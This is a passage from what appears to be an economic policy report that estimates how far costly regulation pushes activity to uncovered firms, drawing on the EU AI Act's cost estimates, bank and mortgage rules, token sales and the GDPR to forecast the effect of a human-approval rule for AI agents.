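Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, gave a figure about ten times as large. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, Mueller estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, replied within months in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It said that Mueller had probably multiplied the study's 17% by all European AI investment, although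 the main duties cover only high-risk systems, and had left out the discount for existing practice. CEPS is plainly right that the 17% should not be applied to all investment, since the cost falls on only a tenth of systems.

The argument over small firms is more evenly balanced. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* estimated that a typical small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. Most of that would go on a quality management system, the set of documented procedures a provider needs. CEPS had estimated that one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff called it "misleading" to include this cost, since most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures. That may be true of a medical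 device maker, but it is much less likely of a four-person start-up, which would have to pay the full setup cost.

Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, used the same cost to argue that an average small firm, with €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin, would see its profits fall by 40%. The 40% figure applies to the first year at most, because the setup cost does not recur and the annual cost of €71,400 is about 7% of the firm's €1 million profit.

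Both sides agree that much depends on how many systems turn out to be high-risk. The Commission assumed 5–15%. Several European AI associations surveyed 113 start-ups for the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), and 33–50% thought their own system would be high-risk. They were judging a draft law, and firms that expect trouble may be more likely to answer such a survey, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

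Later estimates still differ widely. In 2025 the Commission still used its estimate of €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification, and estimated that costs would be about 34% higher if the duties began before technical standards were ready. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE puts compliance at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The high-risk duties have not started, so there are no accounts to check these predictions against, unlike for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

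### From a compliance cost to a forecast

Even a perfect estimate of compliance cost would give only one side of the comparison. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the EU study for estimating only that cost. It lists effects that such studies miss, including higher prices for customers, extra harm to small firms and changes in consumers' trust. Lost sales are the most serious omission when forecasting movement.

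If Voss's average firm pays the full €400,000 compliance cost in the first year and earns €1 million in profit, leaving the EU would save it €400,000 but lose it whatever profit it makes there. Complying is therefore cheaper in that first, most expensive year if the EU provides more than 40% of the firm's profit. From the second year, the threshold is about 7%. European firms of that size probably make most of their money at home, so most would lose more by leaving than by complying.

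Forecasters also make mistakes when they treat a threat to leave as a prediction. In the start-up survey's summary, 16% of respondents were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. In the body of the same report, that figure is around 12%, and about 16% is the share that expected the Act to help their business, so the summary may contain the wrong number. Either way, the question combined firms that might move with firms that might stop developing AI.

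Some threats to leave are real, and suppliers have kept AI products out of particular countries. A government can judge a threat by asking how much profit the company makes in the country, how many actions would need approval, and how much it would cost to leave. A company that would save €120,000 by leaving is probably bargaining if it earns €500,000 in profit there, but the government should believe the threat if the profit is only €80,000.

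## How much activity bank and securities rules have moved

The AI Act's oversight duties have not started, so nobody can yet count the agents they move. But financial regulators have often imposed costly rules on one group of firms and not on its close competitors, and their records are good enough to track where customers went. Three of the cases below concern lending and one concerns sales of digital tokens. Only the first, from Britain, produced a leakage rate.

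### British banks and the foreign branches next door

A capital requirement limits how much a bank can lend relative to the money its shareholders have at stake. At 10%, a bank needs £10 of capital for every £100 of loans, after an adjustment for risk. Between 1998 and 2007, most countries set the same 8% minimum for all their banks. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate figure for each bank, from 8% to 23%, and revised it from time to time.

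The FSA's figure applied to British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' London branches. Those branches followed the figure set by their home regulators, usually 8%. They lent to the same British companies and made at least 40% of the loans in four sectors of the economy.

In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) used quarterly records of 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches to find out what the branches did when the FSA tightened its requirements. They counted loans to non-financial companies but not to households.

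The study found that when the FSA raised a regulated bank's requirement by one percentage point, the bank's lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over that quarter and the next three. The FSA's decisions come close to an experiment because supervisors based them mostly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting, and paid little attention to how fast it was lending. Changes in bad loans did not predict changes in the requirement either.

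That is close to what we would expect from a bank that raises no new capital. The average requirement was 10.8%, and a bank exactly at that level would have to shrink its loans by about 8.5% to reach 11.8% with the same capital. Banks could have raised capital and kept lending, but Aiyar and colleagues found no sign that they did. They complied by lending less.

The effect on the branches was harder to measure. In a boom every lender grows, which hides any shift between them. A branch might also win customers from a bank through better service, so its growth could have caused the bank's decline rather than resulted from it.

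The researchers dealt with this in two steps. First, they gave each branch its own comparison group of regulated lending in the sectors where that branch did business. A branch with 70% of its loans in construction and 30% in hotels would have a group weighted 70% towards regulated banks' construction loans and 30% towards their hotel loans. If the FSA then tightened requirements on the banks that dominate construction lending, this branch's competitors would come under pressure, while the competitors of a branch that lent to farmers would be little affected.

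They then used the FSA's changes as an instrument, something that shifts the supposed cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. They kept only the part of the change in regulated lending that they could predict from the FSA's decisions, and measured how branch lending moved with that part. A change in a British bank's requirement has no obvious way of affecting a German branch except through what the British bank does.

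For every 1% that the FSA's changes took off lending growth in the comparison group, branch lending growth rose by about 3%. That sounds as if the branches more than made up the loss, but the average branch lent £630 million and the average regulated bank £9.5 billion. There were also more branches than banks. Putting the sizes and numbers together gives

Leakage rate ≈ 3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

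So if tighter requirements cut regulated lending by £300 million, the branches added about £100 million.

Aiyar and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, since companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds. They expect less borrowing through those routes, because most business lending depends on local knowledge of the borrower. However, their estimate of how much the banks themselves cut lending may be too high for a rule that applies to all banks. A bank whose requirement rises alone is at a disadvantage against its competitors, so it may cut lending more than it would if they all faced the same increase. The FSA's changes tended to come at similar times, which limits this problem.

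Britain is also an unusual place to measure this. London is a global financial centre where foreign branches outnumber all the regulated banks. A country with few branches might see much less leakage. The authors warn against assuming that the one-third figure holds for other countries, or even for Britain later.

The researchers did not detect regulated banks taking over each other's lost business. These banks' capital requirements averaged about 11%, so a branch with an 8% requirement could make the same loan with less capital. Similarly, if an AI supplier dropped out of the market, its customers would be more likely to go to a supplier that doesn't pay for human approval than to one that does.

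However, the displaced loans were still supervised. They moved from the FSA's requirement to another bank regulator's lower one, so *d*, the relative harm of a displaced unit, was probably not far above one. The same leakage to lenders with no supervisor would have been worse. Regulators later agreed to match some of each other's increases, which should reduce this kind of leakage.

### American mortgages after the financial crisis

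Lenders that take no deposits made about 30% of US home loans in 2007 and about 50% in 2015. Economists call these lenders shadow banks, though many are ordinary mortgage companies. Their share of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves people with weaker credit, rose from about 45% to 75%.

American banks faced several new burdens in those years, as well as new competitors, such as Quicken Loans, that handled nearly the whole loan application online. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, tried to estimate how much of the change each explained.

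They started with four burdens that fell mainly on banks:

- banks had to rebuild their capital, partly to meet new requirements;
- new rules made it more expensive for a bank to hold mortgage servicing rights, the right to collect payments on a loan for a fee;
- lawsuits over conduct before and during the crisis cost lenders billions, and 98% of those in the data were against banks;
- Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, and its lenders came under stricter regulators in 2011.

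Each burden affected some counties more than others, depending on which banks were active there. Suppose one bank made 60% of a county's loans in 2008 and later raised its capital ratio by 8 points, while the other banks raised theirs by 3. The county's exposure is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3, or 6 points. The researchers then compared shadow banks' growth in more exposed counties with their growth in less exposed ones, a method called difference-in-differences.

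Shadow banks grew more in the more exposed counties under all four measures. The table shows the extra growth in a county with one standard deviation more exposure, which is roughly the gap between an average county and a fairly exposed one.

| Burden on banks | Extra rise in shadow banks' market share | Extra rise in their lending, relative to all 2008 lending |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding capital | 3.4 points | 3.4% |
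| Servicing rights | 1.9 points | 1.9% |
| Lawsuits | 2.0 points | 6.5% |
| End of the lenient regulator | 1.2 points | 5.2% |

Over the same period, shadow banks gained about 20 percentage points of market share in the average county. The rows should not be added together, because the researchers tested each burden separately and the same county could be exposed to several.

The timing also fits. In counties that had relied on the lenient regulator, shadow banks made sharp gains in 2011, when that regulator closed. In counties whose banks held many servicing rights, the gains came in 2013, when the Federal Reserve finalised that rule.

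If a new rule pushes loans out of banks by the same amount everywhere, a comparison between exposed and unexposed counties will miss the effect. To get a national figure, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which banks, traditional shadow banks and online lenders compete for borrowers, who choose by interest rate and quality of service. The model represents regulation as a chance that a bank can't lend to a particular borrower at all.

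They then ran the model with regulation and online technology both frozen at their 2008 level, and shadow banks hardly grew. Shadow banks gained about 12 of the 20 points when only regulation changed and about 6 when only technology changed, which leaves 2 points unexplained. Those gains are the source of the figures people quote from the paper, 60% for regulation and 30% for technology.

The 60% estimate is less certain than the county results. Nobody observes how often regulation stops a bank from making a loan, so the model infers it. It predicts banks' market share from the interest rates and service quality of each kind of lender, then attributes any shortfall since 2008 to regulatory burden. It also assumes that the gap in service quality between banks and traditional shadow banks stayed the same. If bank executives had become less willing to make mortgages after the crisis for reasons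 unrelated to regulation, the model would attribute that to regulation too. The jumps in 2011 and 2013 make it hard to believe that regulation had no effect, but they don't establish whether its share was 60% or 40%.

Borrowers moved to shadow banks because banks had become less willing to lend to them, or because applying online was easier. Price had little to do with the move, since traditional shadow banks charged only about 0.03 percentage points less than banks for similar loans, and online lenders charged 0.13 points more. Similarly, an AI supplier whose agent stops every few minutes for approval could lose customers to a more expensive supplier whose agent doesn't.

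The displaced mortgages were not much worse either. Among loans that the government-backed buyers accepted, those from shadow banks were about 0.02 percentage points more likely to fall seriously behind on payments within two years. Those buyers set the loan standards for all lenders, so *d* measured by defaults was again close to one.

### Why 60% is not a leakage rate

The British figure of one third and the American figure of 60% measure different things. The British figure is a leakage rate, which divides the growth in lending that regulation caused outside its reach by the fall in lending within it. The American figure divides the growth that regulation caused outside its reach by all the growth there, whatever the cause, so it doesn't show how much regulation reduced bank lending.

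Suppose lending by uncovered firms grows by 20 units, and a rule caused 12 of them. The rule explains 60% of the growth in every row below, but the leakage rate depends on how much covered lending the rule cut.

| Fall in covered lending caused by the rule | Share of uncovered growth explained | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 60% | 100% |
| 24 units | 60% | 50% |
| 36 units | 60% | 33% |
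| 120 units | 60% | 10% |

Market shares can also mislead, because they always sum to 100%. If banks cut their lending from 70 units to 40 and shadow banks stay at 30, the shadow banks' share rises from 30% to 43%, even though no loans moved and the borrowers the banks dropped got nothing. Anyone who treated shares as amounts would wrongly report leakage of 100%. Buchak and colleagues avoid this in their county tests by also measuring the amount that shadow banks lent, which rose. Some lending therefore did move, but the 60% figure doesn't measure what fraction of the lost bank lending moved.

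With AI agents, people are more likely to make the opposite mistake. For example, uncovered agent activity might grow by 1,000 units in a year, nearly all of it because agents got better and cheaper. In the same year, a rule might cut covered activity by 10 units, all of which reappear outside. Leakage is then 100%, because the rule only moved the activity, but the rule can seem harmless because it explains just 1% of the growth.

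### The guidance on risky corporate loans

In March 2013 three American agencies, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), told banks to be more careful with leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt or have poor credit ratings. The agencies worried about rapid growth and falling standards, which reminded them of mortgages before 2008. Their guidance set out expectations for underwriting, valuation and the handling of problem loans, but it did not ban anything.

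*Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016), a Liberty Street Economics post by three New York Fed researchers, tracked new leveraged loans, meaning those with an interest rate at least 2.5 percentage points above the benchmark at which banks lend to each other. Their volume peaked around the time of the guidance and then fell. They also fell as a share of all corporate lending, so a general drop in demand for loans doesn't fully explain the decline. The largest banks cut back the most, while nonbanks, such as private equity firms, lent more.

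The total still fell, which suggests that nonbanks replaced only part of what the banks gave up. Nobody has turned these figures into a leakage rate, which would require an estimate of how the market would have developed without the guidance.

The same researchers changed the timing in the later journal version. *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies clarified it in November 2014. The agencies explained that the guidance also covered nonbank subsidiaries of banking groups, loans bought from other lenders, and loans that a bank made only to sell. These had been the obvious ways around the guidance, and once the agencies closed them, the lending went to firms outside the banking groups.

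Someone who looked for displacement in the summer of 2014 would have found very little and might have concluded that the guidance was harmless. Firms respond when they believe a supervisor will act, which can be long after guidance is published. The case also shows that formally non-binding guidance can shift a lot of activity when examiners visit a bank regularly and can make things difficult for it. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents has no such examiners behind it.

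### Risk that came back through the funding

After the guidance, nonbanks borrowed more from banks. Kim and colleagues think this borrowing may have funded the nonbanks' new leveraged loans, although they could not trace the money.

If they are right, part of the risk returned to the banks that the guidance was meant to protect. Suppose banks cut leveraged lending to a group of companies by $100 million, a private equity fund replaces $40 million of it, and the fund borrows $25 million of that from a bank. Leakage is 40%, and the banks' exposure to the companies has fallen by only $75 million, because the bank that lent to the fund still depends on those companies to repay.

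The returning $25 million is safer for the bank than a direct loan would be. The fund's investors put in $15 million, and they normally lose all of it before the bank loses anything. But the bank now deals with the fund and knows less about the companies that borrow from it. A regulator who looked only at the banks' direct leveraged loans would overstate how much risk had left the banks.

The American mortgage market had a different link of this kind. Shadow banks kept almost none of their loans. They sold them, increasingly to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages, or made loans that the government insured. By 2015, nearly 80% of the online lenders' loans had some form of government guarantee, according to Buchak and colleagues. Taxpayers therefore still carried much of the risk, even though mortgage lending had moved away from bank regulators.

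A lack of funding can also limit the shift, because rivals that the rules don't cover can grow only as fast as someone will fund them. When private investors stopped buying risky mortgages in 2007, several large shadow banks went bankrupt or sold themselves to banks. Shadow banks' share among the 50 largest lenders fell to roughly 15%. Without Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the new rules of the following years might have led to fewer mortgages rather than a shift to other lenders.

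### Whether nonbanks watched their borrowers less

The harm from a displaced leveraged loan depends partly on how well the new lender monitors the borrower, and the evidence on nonbanks' monitoring conflicts. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks. Biswas, Ozkan and Yin (2025), in *Non-bank lending and firm performance*, examined 12,900 leveraged loans made between 1997 and 2016 and found several signs that nonbanks monitored borrowers less than banks did.

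About 50% of the nonbank loans included financial covenants, compared with 68% of the bank loans. These covenants are promises to keep debt or earnings within set limits, and they give a lender a reason to check the borrower's accounts and a right to step in early. Nonbank loans also had longer terms, so the lender had fewer occasions to reassess the borrower.

Nonbanks lend to weaker companies, which could explain their borrowers' worse results, so Biswas and colleagues reweighted the bank borrowers until their average size, debt, profitability and risk matched those of the nonbank borrowers. The nonbank borrowers' operating earnings over the next three years were still 1.1 percentage points lower, or about a tenth of the average. They also spent more on acquisitions, and their share prices swung more.

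Companies that borrowed only from nonbanks in a given year had earnings 1.9 points lower than bank borrowers. Nonbank borrowers that also had a loan arranged by a bank that year showed almost no gap. Bank monitoring may explain this, because one bank loan should not make that much difference if nonbanks simply attracted badly run companies. But banks may also have turned down the worst of those companies, which would produce the same pattern without any monitoring.

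The researchers then used the 2014 clarification as a test. They compared companies in states with strict bank regulators to companies in states with more lenient ones, assuming that banks in the strict states would pull back more. After the clarification, companies in strict states became 5.6 percentage points more likely to borrow from a nonbank, and their profits fell relative to the others. This comparison accounts for some hidden differences between the two kinds of borrower. But it can't separate the effect of weaker monitoring from that of a credit shortage, because banks in the strict states also made fewer leveraged loans, and companies that can't borrow enough may do badly however closely they are monitored.

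On balance, the evidence for weaker monitoring is fairly good, which is a reason to set *d* above one for the borrowing companies. For the safety of banks, which was the agencies' concern, *d* may well be below one, because a loss to a hedge fund's investors is less dangerous to the banking system than the same loss at a bank with insured deposits.

In December 2025 the OCC and the FDIC withdrew the leveraged lending guidance, arguing that it had been too restrictive and had pushed this lending outside the regulatory perimeter. The Federal Reserve, which had issued the guidance with them, did not join the announcement.

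The agencies had made displacement an official reason to abandon a rule. The research supports their claim that lending had moved, but the move alone doesn't show that the guidance failed. The guidance was meant to reduce risky lending by banks, and it did. Whether withdrawing it was wise depends on how much of the lending will now return to banks and whether it does less harm there. A government that drops an AI oversight rule because agents have moved should have to answer the same two questions about the agents.

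### Token sales after the DAO Report

In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a report on The DAO, an investment fund run by software that had sold about $150 million worth of digital tokens in 2016. The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities, so anyone who sold similar tokens to Americans would have to register the sale or qualify for an exemption. The SEC brought no charges and made no new law, but the report showed founders that existing law applied to such sales.

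A founder could respond by running the sale from Europe and shutting out American buyers. This costs far less than moving a bank. It takes a foundation, a few lawyers and a website that blocks American addresses, and the product is code that buyers can receive anywhere. Such sales should therefore be more likely than other financial activity to move abroad in response to regulation.

The SEC's effect is hard to isolate because much else about the market changed in the same months. The price of ether, the currency in which many buyers paid, rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to over $700 at the end. Token sales multiplied nearly everywhere, so sales in Europe would likely have risen after July even without the SEC. China then banned token sales in September, which would have raised Europe's share of the world total even if no American founder had moved.

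Switzerland had also attracted these projects well before the report. The foundation behind Ethereum, the network on which most of the tokens ran, had been in Zug since 2014. Tezos, a project with an American company behind it, raised $232 million through a Zug foundation in the first half of July 2017, days before the SEC's report. Its founders may have chosen Zug because they expected the SEC to act, or because they liked Swiss foundation law and taxes.

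Comparing Europe with America before and after July doesn't solve the problem, and it counts displaced sales twice if Europe is treated as unaffected. If 10 sales move from New York to Zug, America loses 10 and Europe gains 10, so the gap between them changes by 20. A better comparison group would be one that grew with the boom but that the SEC's report didn't affect, such as token sales by founders who had never planned to sell to Americans.

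Founders who moved abroad did not always escape American securities law, either, because it applies to foreign sellers when they sell to Americans. Telegram, the messaging company run from Dubai, raised $1.7 billion in 2018 for a planned token, about a quarter of it from Americans. The SEC sued, and in 2020 Telegram agreed to return $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty. Sales like Telegram's therefore don't count as leakage.

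### What made it easier to move

The cases differ in how easily customers could switch, who was waiting to serve them, and where the new supplier got its money.

| Case | How easily customers could switch | Nearest uncovered rival | Where the rival's money came from | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British business loans | Fairly easily, to a lender in the same city | Branches of foreign banks | Mostly their own banking groups | Leakage of about one third |
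| American mortgages | Easily, above all for standard loans | Mortgage companies with 30% of the market already | Sales to government-backed buyers | Regulation explains about 60% of their growth in share |
| Leveraged loans | Fairly easily for large companies | Private equity and other funds | Investors, and loans from banks | A shift to nonbanks, with no leakage rate |
| Token sales | Very easily for sellers | Foundations in Switzerland and elsewhere | Buyers around the world | A shift that is hard to separate from the boom |

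In the three lending cases, the competitors outside the rule were already in business when it took effect. The British branches had customers and staff, and the mortgage companies had been through one boom. None of them had to build anything new before taking over the banks' borrowers. A rule that takes effect before such competitors are established may push much less activity to them at first.

Standard work moved most easily. Online mortgage lenders did best in refinancing, where a borrower replaces an old loan on a house they already own. Somebody had checked the title and inspected the building when the borrower bought it, so mostly paperwork remained. Lending that depends on knowing the borrower is harder for a new lender to take over, which is why Aiyar and colleagues expected less leakage to banks with no office in Britain.

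### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

The lending rules bound the lender, so a builder could leave a British bank for a German bank's London branch without the builder or the branch breaking a rule. But the example rule binds the user of an agent, so a firm in the country still has to approve every payment after it switches to a foreign supplier.

For that reason alone, the British figure of one third is unsuitable for a forecast of the example rule's effect. It fits better if a government puts the duty on domestic suppliers but lets foreign ones sell to the same customers without it. Foreign suppliers would then be like the London branches, selling the same product to the same buyers with lower costs.

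The supply of agents can also grow faster than the supply of loans did. Each extra loan used up some of a branch's capital, and each extra mortgage needed a buyer. An agent supplier can serve another thousand firms by running the same software again, provided it can rent enough computing power. This points to more leakage than in lending. The nature of the work does too, because paying an invoice is closer to refinancing a mortgage than to judging whether a troubled company will survive. A firm that has connected one agent to its accounts can usually connect another.

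Other differences point to less leakage. A company that can't get a loan from its bank has to find another lender or go without, but a firm that dislikes approving payments can have its agent prepare them and a clerk send them in one batch. British banks could also have raised capital to comply without shrinking, but mostly they did not. Raising capital is slow and expensive, whereas a firm with 20 payments a day can comply in a few minutes.

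Agents are tied to firms that regulators can reach by something like the funding link. Most of their payments end up at a bank or a card company, and many self-hosted agents still depend on a company's online model. Some of the risk therefore returns to those firms, for example when a bank has to refund a payment that an unsupervised agent got wrong. The firms can also set conditions, much as Fannie Mae decides which mortgages it will buy. This link covers payments much better than deletions, because an agent doesn't need a bank to delete files on its owner's computer.

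The British estimate was possible because the Bank of England collected quarterly data on every bank's lending by sector, for branches as well as regulated banks. No authority collects similar data on the actions of AI agents, so for now forecasters have to rely on judgement. For a rule that binds only domestic suppliers of payment agents, one third is a reasonable starting point, and the ease of copying software is a reason to go higher. For the example rule, the starting point should be well below a third among large firms, which have auditors and customers at home. Individuals who host their own agents need a separate estimate, because nobody in these four cases could provide their own loans in the same way.

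## What data protection law moved and what it did not

The lending rules in Britain and the United States covered only some lenders, and borrowers could switch to others nearby. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a better guide to the effects of a broad rule on AI agents, because it covers nearly every business in the EU and foreign firms that serve people there. It has also applied since May 2018, so economists have had time to measure what changed.

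### Whom the GDPR covers

Under the GDPR, a firm needs a legal basis, such as consent, to collect or use personal data. It must keep the data secure, record what it does with them, report breaches promptly, and fulfil valid requests to correct or delete them. Some firms must also appoint a data protection officer and assess risky projects in advance. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the earlier national laws, the maximum ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, according to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022).

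The GDPR gives small firms some relief on paperwork but no general exemption. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*) collected 1,730 published fines, a quarter of which were for less than €2,000 and against small businesses. California's privacy law is narrower, covering only businesses that have over $25 million in revenue, trade in the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing data (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026, *Global Web, Local Privacy?*).

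The GDPR applies to any firm established in the EU, wherever its users are, and to any firm abroad that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A Paris company that moves its servers to Virginia is still covered, and so is a Californian company that sells to Parisians. Activity falls outside the GDPR only when both the firm and the users are outside the EU. That leaves two lawful ways to avoid it. A foreign firm can stop serving Europeans, or a firm in the EU can serve its non-European customers through a company outside the EU.

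### Data storage and computing

In a paper revised in February 2026, Demirer and colleagues used records from one of the largest cloud providers, a company that rents out storage and computing power over the internet. They compared about 16,000 European firms with about as many American firms, matched by industry and by cloud use before the law.

In the first year of the GDPR, the European firms' storage fell by about 13% relative to the American firms', and in the second year the gap reached 26%. The gap in computing was 8% in the first year and 15% in the second. (These figures are differences in logarithms. As ordinary percentages, the second-year gaps are about 23% and 14%.) The European firms may have kept adding data, only more slowly than the American firms, rather than deleting any. Manufacturers cut back most on storage, by 40%, compared with 25% for software firms and 18% for other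 services.

The researchers then estimated what the law cost firms. They first estimated how firms respond to changes in cloud prices, and found that firms use data and computing together, so a firm that stores less also computes less. From this they calculated that data must have become 22% more expensive on average to explain the cutback after 2018. But data made up only 23% of firms' combined spending on data and computing, and most firms spend far more on staff and equipment than on either. Total production costs therefore rose by about 0.6% in software, 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing. Across all the industries studied, the increase comes to €18.1 billion a year.

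A cost increase of that size gives a firm little reason to move. Even a software company would save only 0.6% of its variable costs by leaving, and it would lose its European customers. The example rule would be much more expensive for a firm with a busy agent, so that firm would have more to gain from avoiding it than most firms had from avoiding the GDPR.

Demirer and colleagues checked whether the missing data had moved to another cloud provider or to the firms' own machines. The results were similar for firms that used only the provider studied and for start-ups, which rarely own servers. European firms were also less likely than American ones to leave the cloud.

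The study could not properly check whether firms moved data abroad, because it excluded every firm that had used data centres in both Europe and the United States before the law. Those multinationals could have shifted data across the Atlantic most easily. The 26% is therefore the denominator of the leakage rate, the fall in covered activity, and the study has no figure for the numerator. One piece of evidence against a move is that firms that had operated only in Europe were no more likely than American firms to expand across the Atlantic afterwards. But moving their servers would not have freed them from the GDPR.

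### Data centres under transfer rules

The GDPR also restricts the transfer of personal data to countries whose protection the EU does not consider adequate, unless the sender adds safeguards such as special contract terms. Many other countries have similar rules. A firm can comply by processing the data inside the country that made the rule, so a transfer rule may draw computing into that country.

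In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) looked for this effect in a database of new data centres. They had a language model rate each country's law from 0 (no restriction) to 6 (a permit required before every transfer) and checked a large sample of the ratings by hand. Between 2010 and 2024, 63 countries adopted a law at least as strict as the GDPR.

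After adopting a data protection law, the average country opened about 0.8 more data centres a year than expected, or roughly 36% more, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be a decrease. Among countries with above-median GDP, the increase was 1.2 a year, or 40%, which is much too large to attribute to chance. Countries with lower GDP showed no effect. Cryptocurrency data centres also showed no effect. They process no personal data, so they gain nothing from complying with rules on transferring it. Their lack of growth makes a general building boom a less likely explanation for the increase.

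Kässi and Lehdonvirta checked whether the new centres had replaced ones that would otherwise have opened in neighbouring countries. They added up openings in the rest of each country's region and found no change after the law passed. Their test would not detect a shift between distant hubs, for instance from the United States to the EU.

The fall in computing that Demirer and colleagues found is compatible with an increase in data centres, because firms can use less computing in total but more of it at home. Suppose a country's firms use 100 units of computing, 40 of them at home. A new rule makes them do 60% at home, where computing costs more, so they cut their total use to 90 units. They now use 54 units at home, 14 more than before. If computing at home were far more expensive, the total could shrink so much that domestic use fell too. Consistent with this, the increase in data centres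 was larger in countries with cheap electricity.

The example rule would not bring agents into the country in this way, because it requires a person's approval wherever the software runs. To get the same effect, a government would also have to require agents to run within its borders, which would be a different and probably more expensive rule.

### Websites outside the law

A typical web page connects to other companies' servers, for example to load advertisements or count visitors, and each connection can pass on data about the visitor. Peukert and colleagues counted these connections on 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They grouped the sites by where the firm was based and where its audience was.

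| Firm based in | Audience in | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in connections just after it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% |
| EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% |
| Elsewhere | EU | Yes | −4.5% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% |

Sites that the law did not cover also cut their connections, which is negative leakage. A rough estimate from the published figures is that connections fell by about 40,400 on covered sites and 23,000 on uncovered ones. The estimate is each group's percentage fall multiplied by its number of sites and their average number of connections before the law.

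Leakage rate ≈ −23,000 ÷ 40,400 ≈ −0.57

Sites not covered by the law dropped 57 connections for every 100 that covered sites dropped. The percentage drop was much smaller among uncovered sites, but that group had more sites than the other three groups combined.

That estimate is probably too favourable to the GDPR. Peukert and colleagues had no comparison group, because even sites the law did not cover reacted, so they measured a sudden change in May 2018 and attributed it to the law. They also had visitor data for fewer than 40% of the sites and inferred the audience of the rest from domain names and languages. An English-language .com site with many Irish readers could easily have been classed as uncovered, although the law applied to it.

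The effect also faded. In a 2020 VoxEU column, the same research team split the sites by audience alone and reported falls of 8.1% for EU audiences and 2.4% for others. They estimated that non-EU sites returned to their old level within four months, and predicted that EU sites would do so after 22 months, though they had only six months of data after the law took effect. The researchers suggest that website operators were cautious while nobody knew how regulators would interpret the law, then relaxed as official guidance came out and competitors carried on unpunished.

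By November 2018, sites not covered by the law had more third-party connections than before it took effect. Connections had been growing for years and these sites had returned to that trend, so the increase was not displacement. Leakage therefore went from clearly negative to about zero over the summer. Third-party cookies, small files that let another company recognise a visitor later, were back at their old level on uncovered sites by October, while the fall lasted longer on covered sites.

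According to the column, websites with European audiences moved some of their connections from service providers outside the EU to providers inside it, as one would expect if they wanted to avoid the transfer rules.

### One standard or two

Research on privacy policies seems to disagree about how often firms extend the GDPR's protections to everyone. NYU Law's *Catching Spills* reported in 2024 that Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler had compared the policies on 177 firms' American and European websites and found that 75% of the firms used the same text for both. But Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects*, a 2022 study of 693 websites' policies, found that only a small minority of American services adopted GDPR-compliant policies worldwide.

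This is probably because a policy can be identical on both websites and still include a section that only Europeans can use. Frankenreiter found that most American services that updated their policies actively limited at least some of the new protections to people in the EU. In a summary for ProMarket, Frankenreiter added that these limits applied to some of the most important rights. A count of identical texts therefore overstates how far the protections spread.

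The researchers also disagree about why some firms extended EU protections to American users. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler attribute the spread to the cost of running two standards inside one firm, and found no sign that firms feared punishment over their American policies. The best predictor of whether a firm extended the protections was a physical office in the EU, where in-house lawyers may have persuaded their American colleagues to take the law seriously. Frankenreiter doubts that the cost of separate treatment explains much, since so many firms treated European and American users separately.

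Two studies from 2026 visited the same websites from different countries to measure what the sites do, which matters more than what they promise in their policies. Yu and colleagues loaded 525 popular sites from ten countries and could compare 420 of them across all ten. Sites made an average of 4.8 tracker connections for visitors in Germany and Spain, about half the average of 9.7 in the other eight countries. California had the highest average, at 11.7.

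Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, 97 showed none anywhere, and many of the rest showed one in only two or three countries. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* notes that these were nearly always Germany and Spain, sometimes with Brazil or California. Yu and colleagues call this a "Brussels shield" because it protects Europeans and does little for anyone else. Even the sites with banners everywhere are weak evidence of a Brussels effect, since a site can show the same banner in two countries and load more trackers in one.

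Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *RegTrack*, visited 743 sites from eight locations and also clicked "accept". On sites with banners, a visitor in France met 9.3 advertising and tracking domains before clicking, and one in Ohio met 48.5. After accepting, the French visitor met 33.9 and the Ohioan 56.2. Earlier research found that 72% of people accept everything. If that held in both places, the average would be

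France: 0.72 × 33.9 + 0.28 × 9.3 ≈ 27

Ohio: 0.72 × 56.2 + 0.28 × 48.5 ≈ 54

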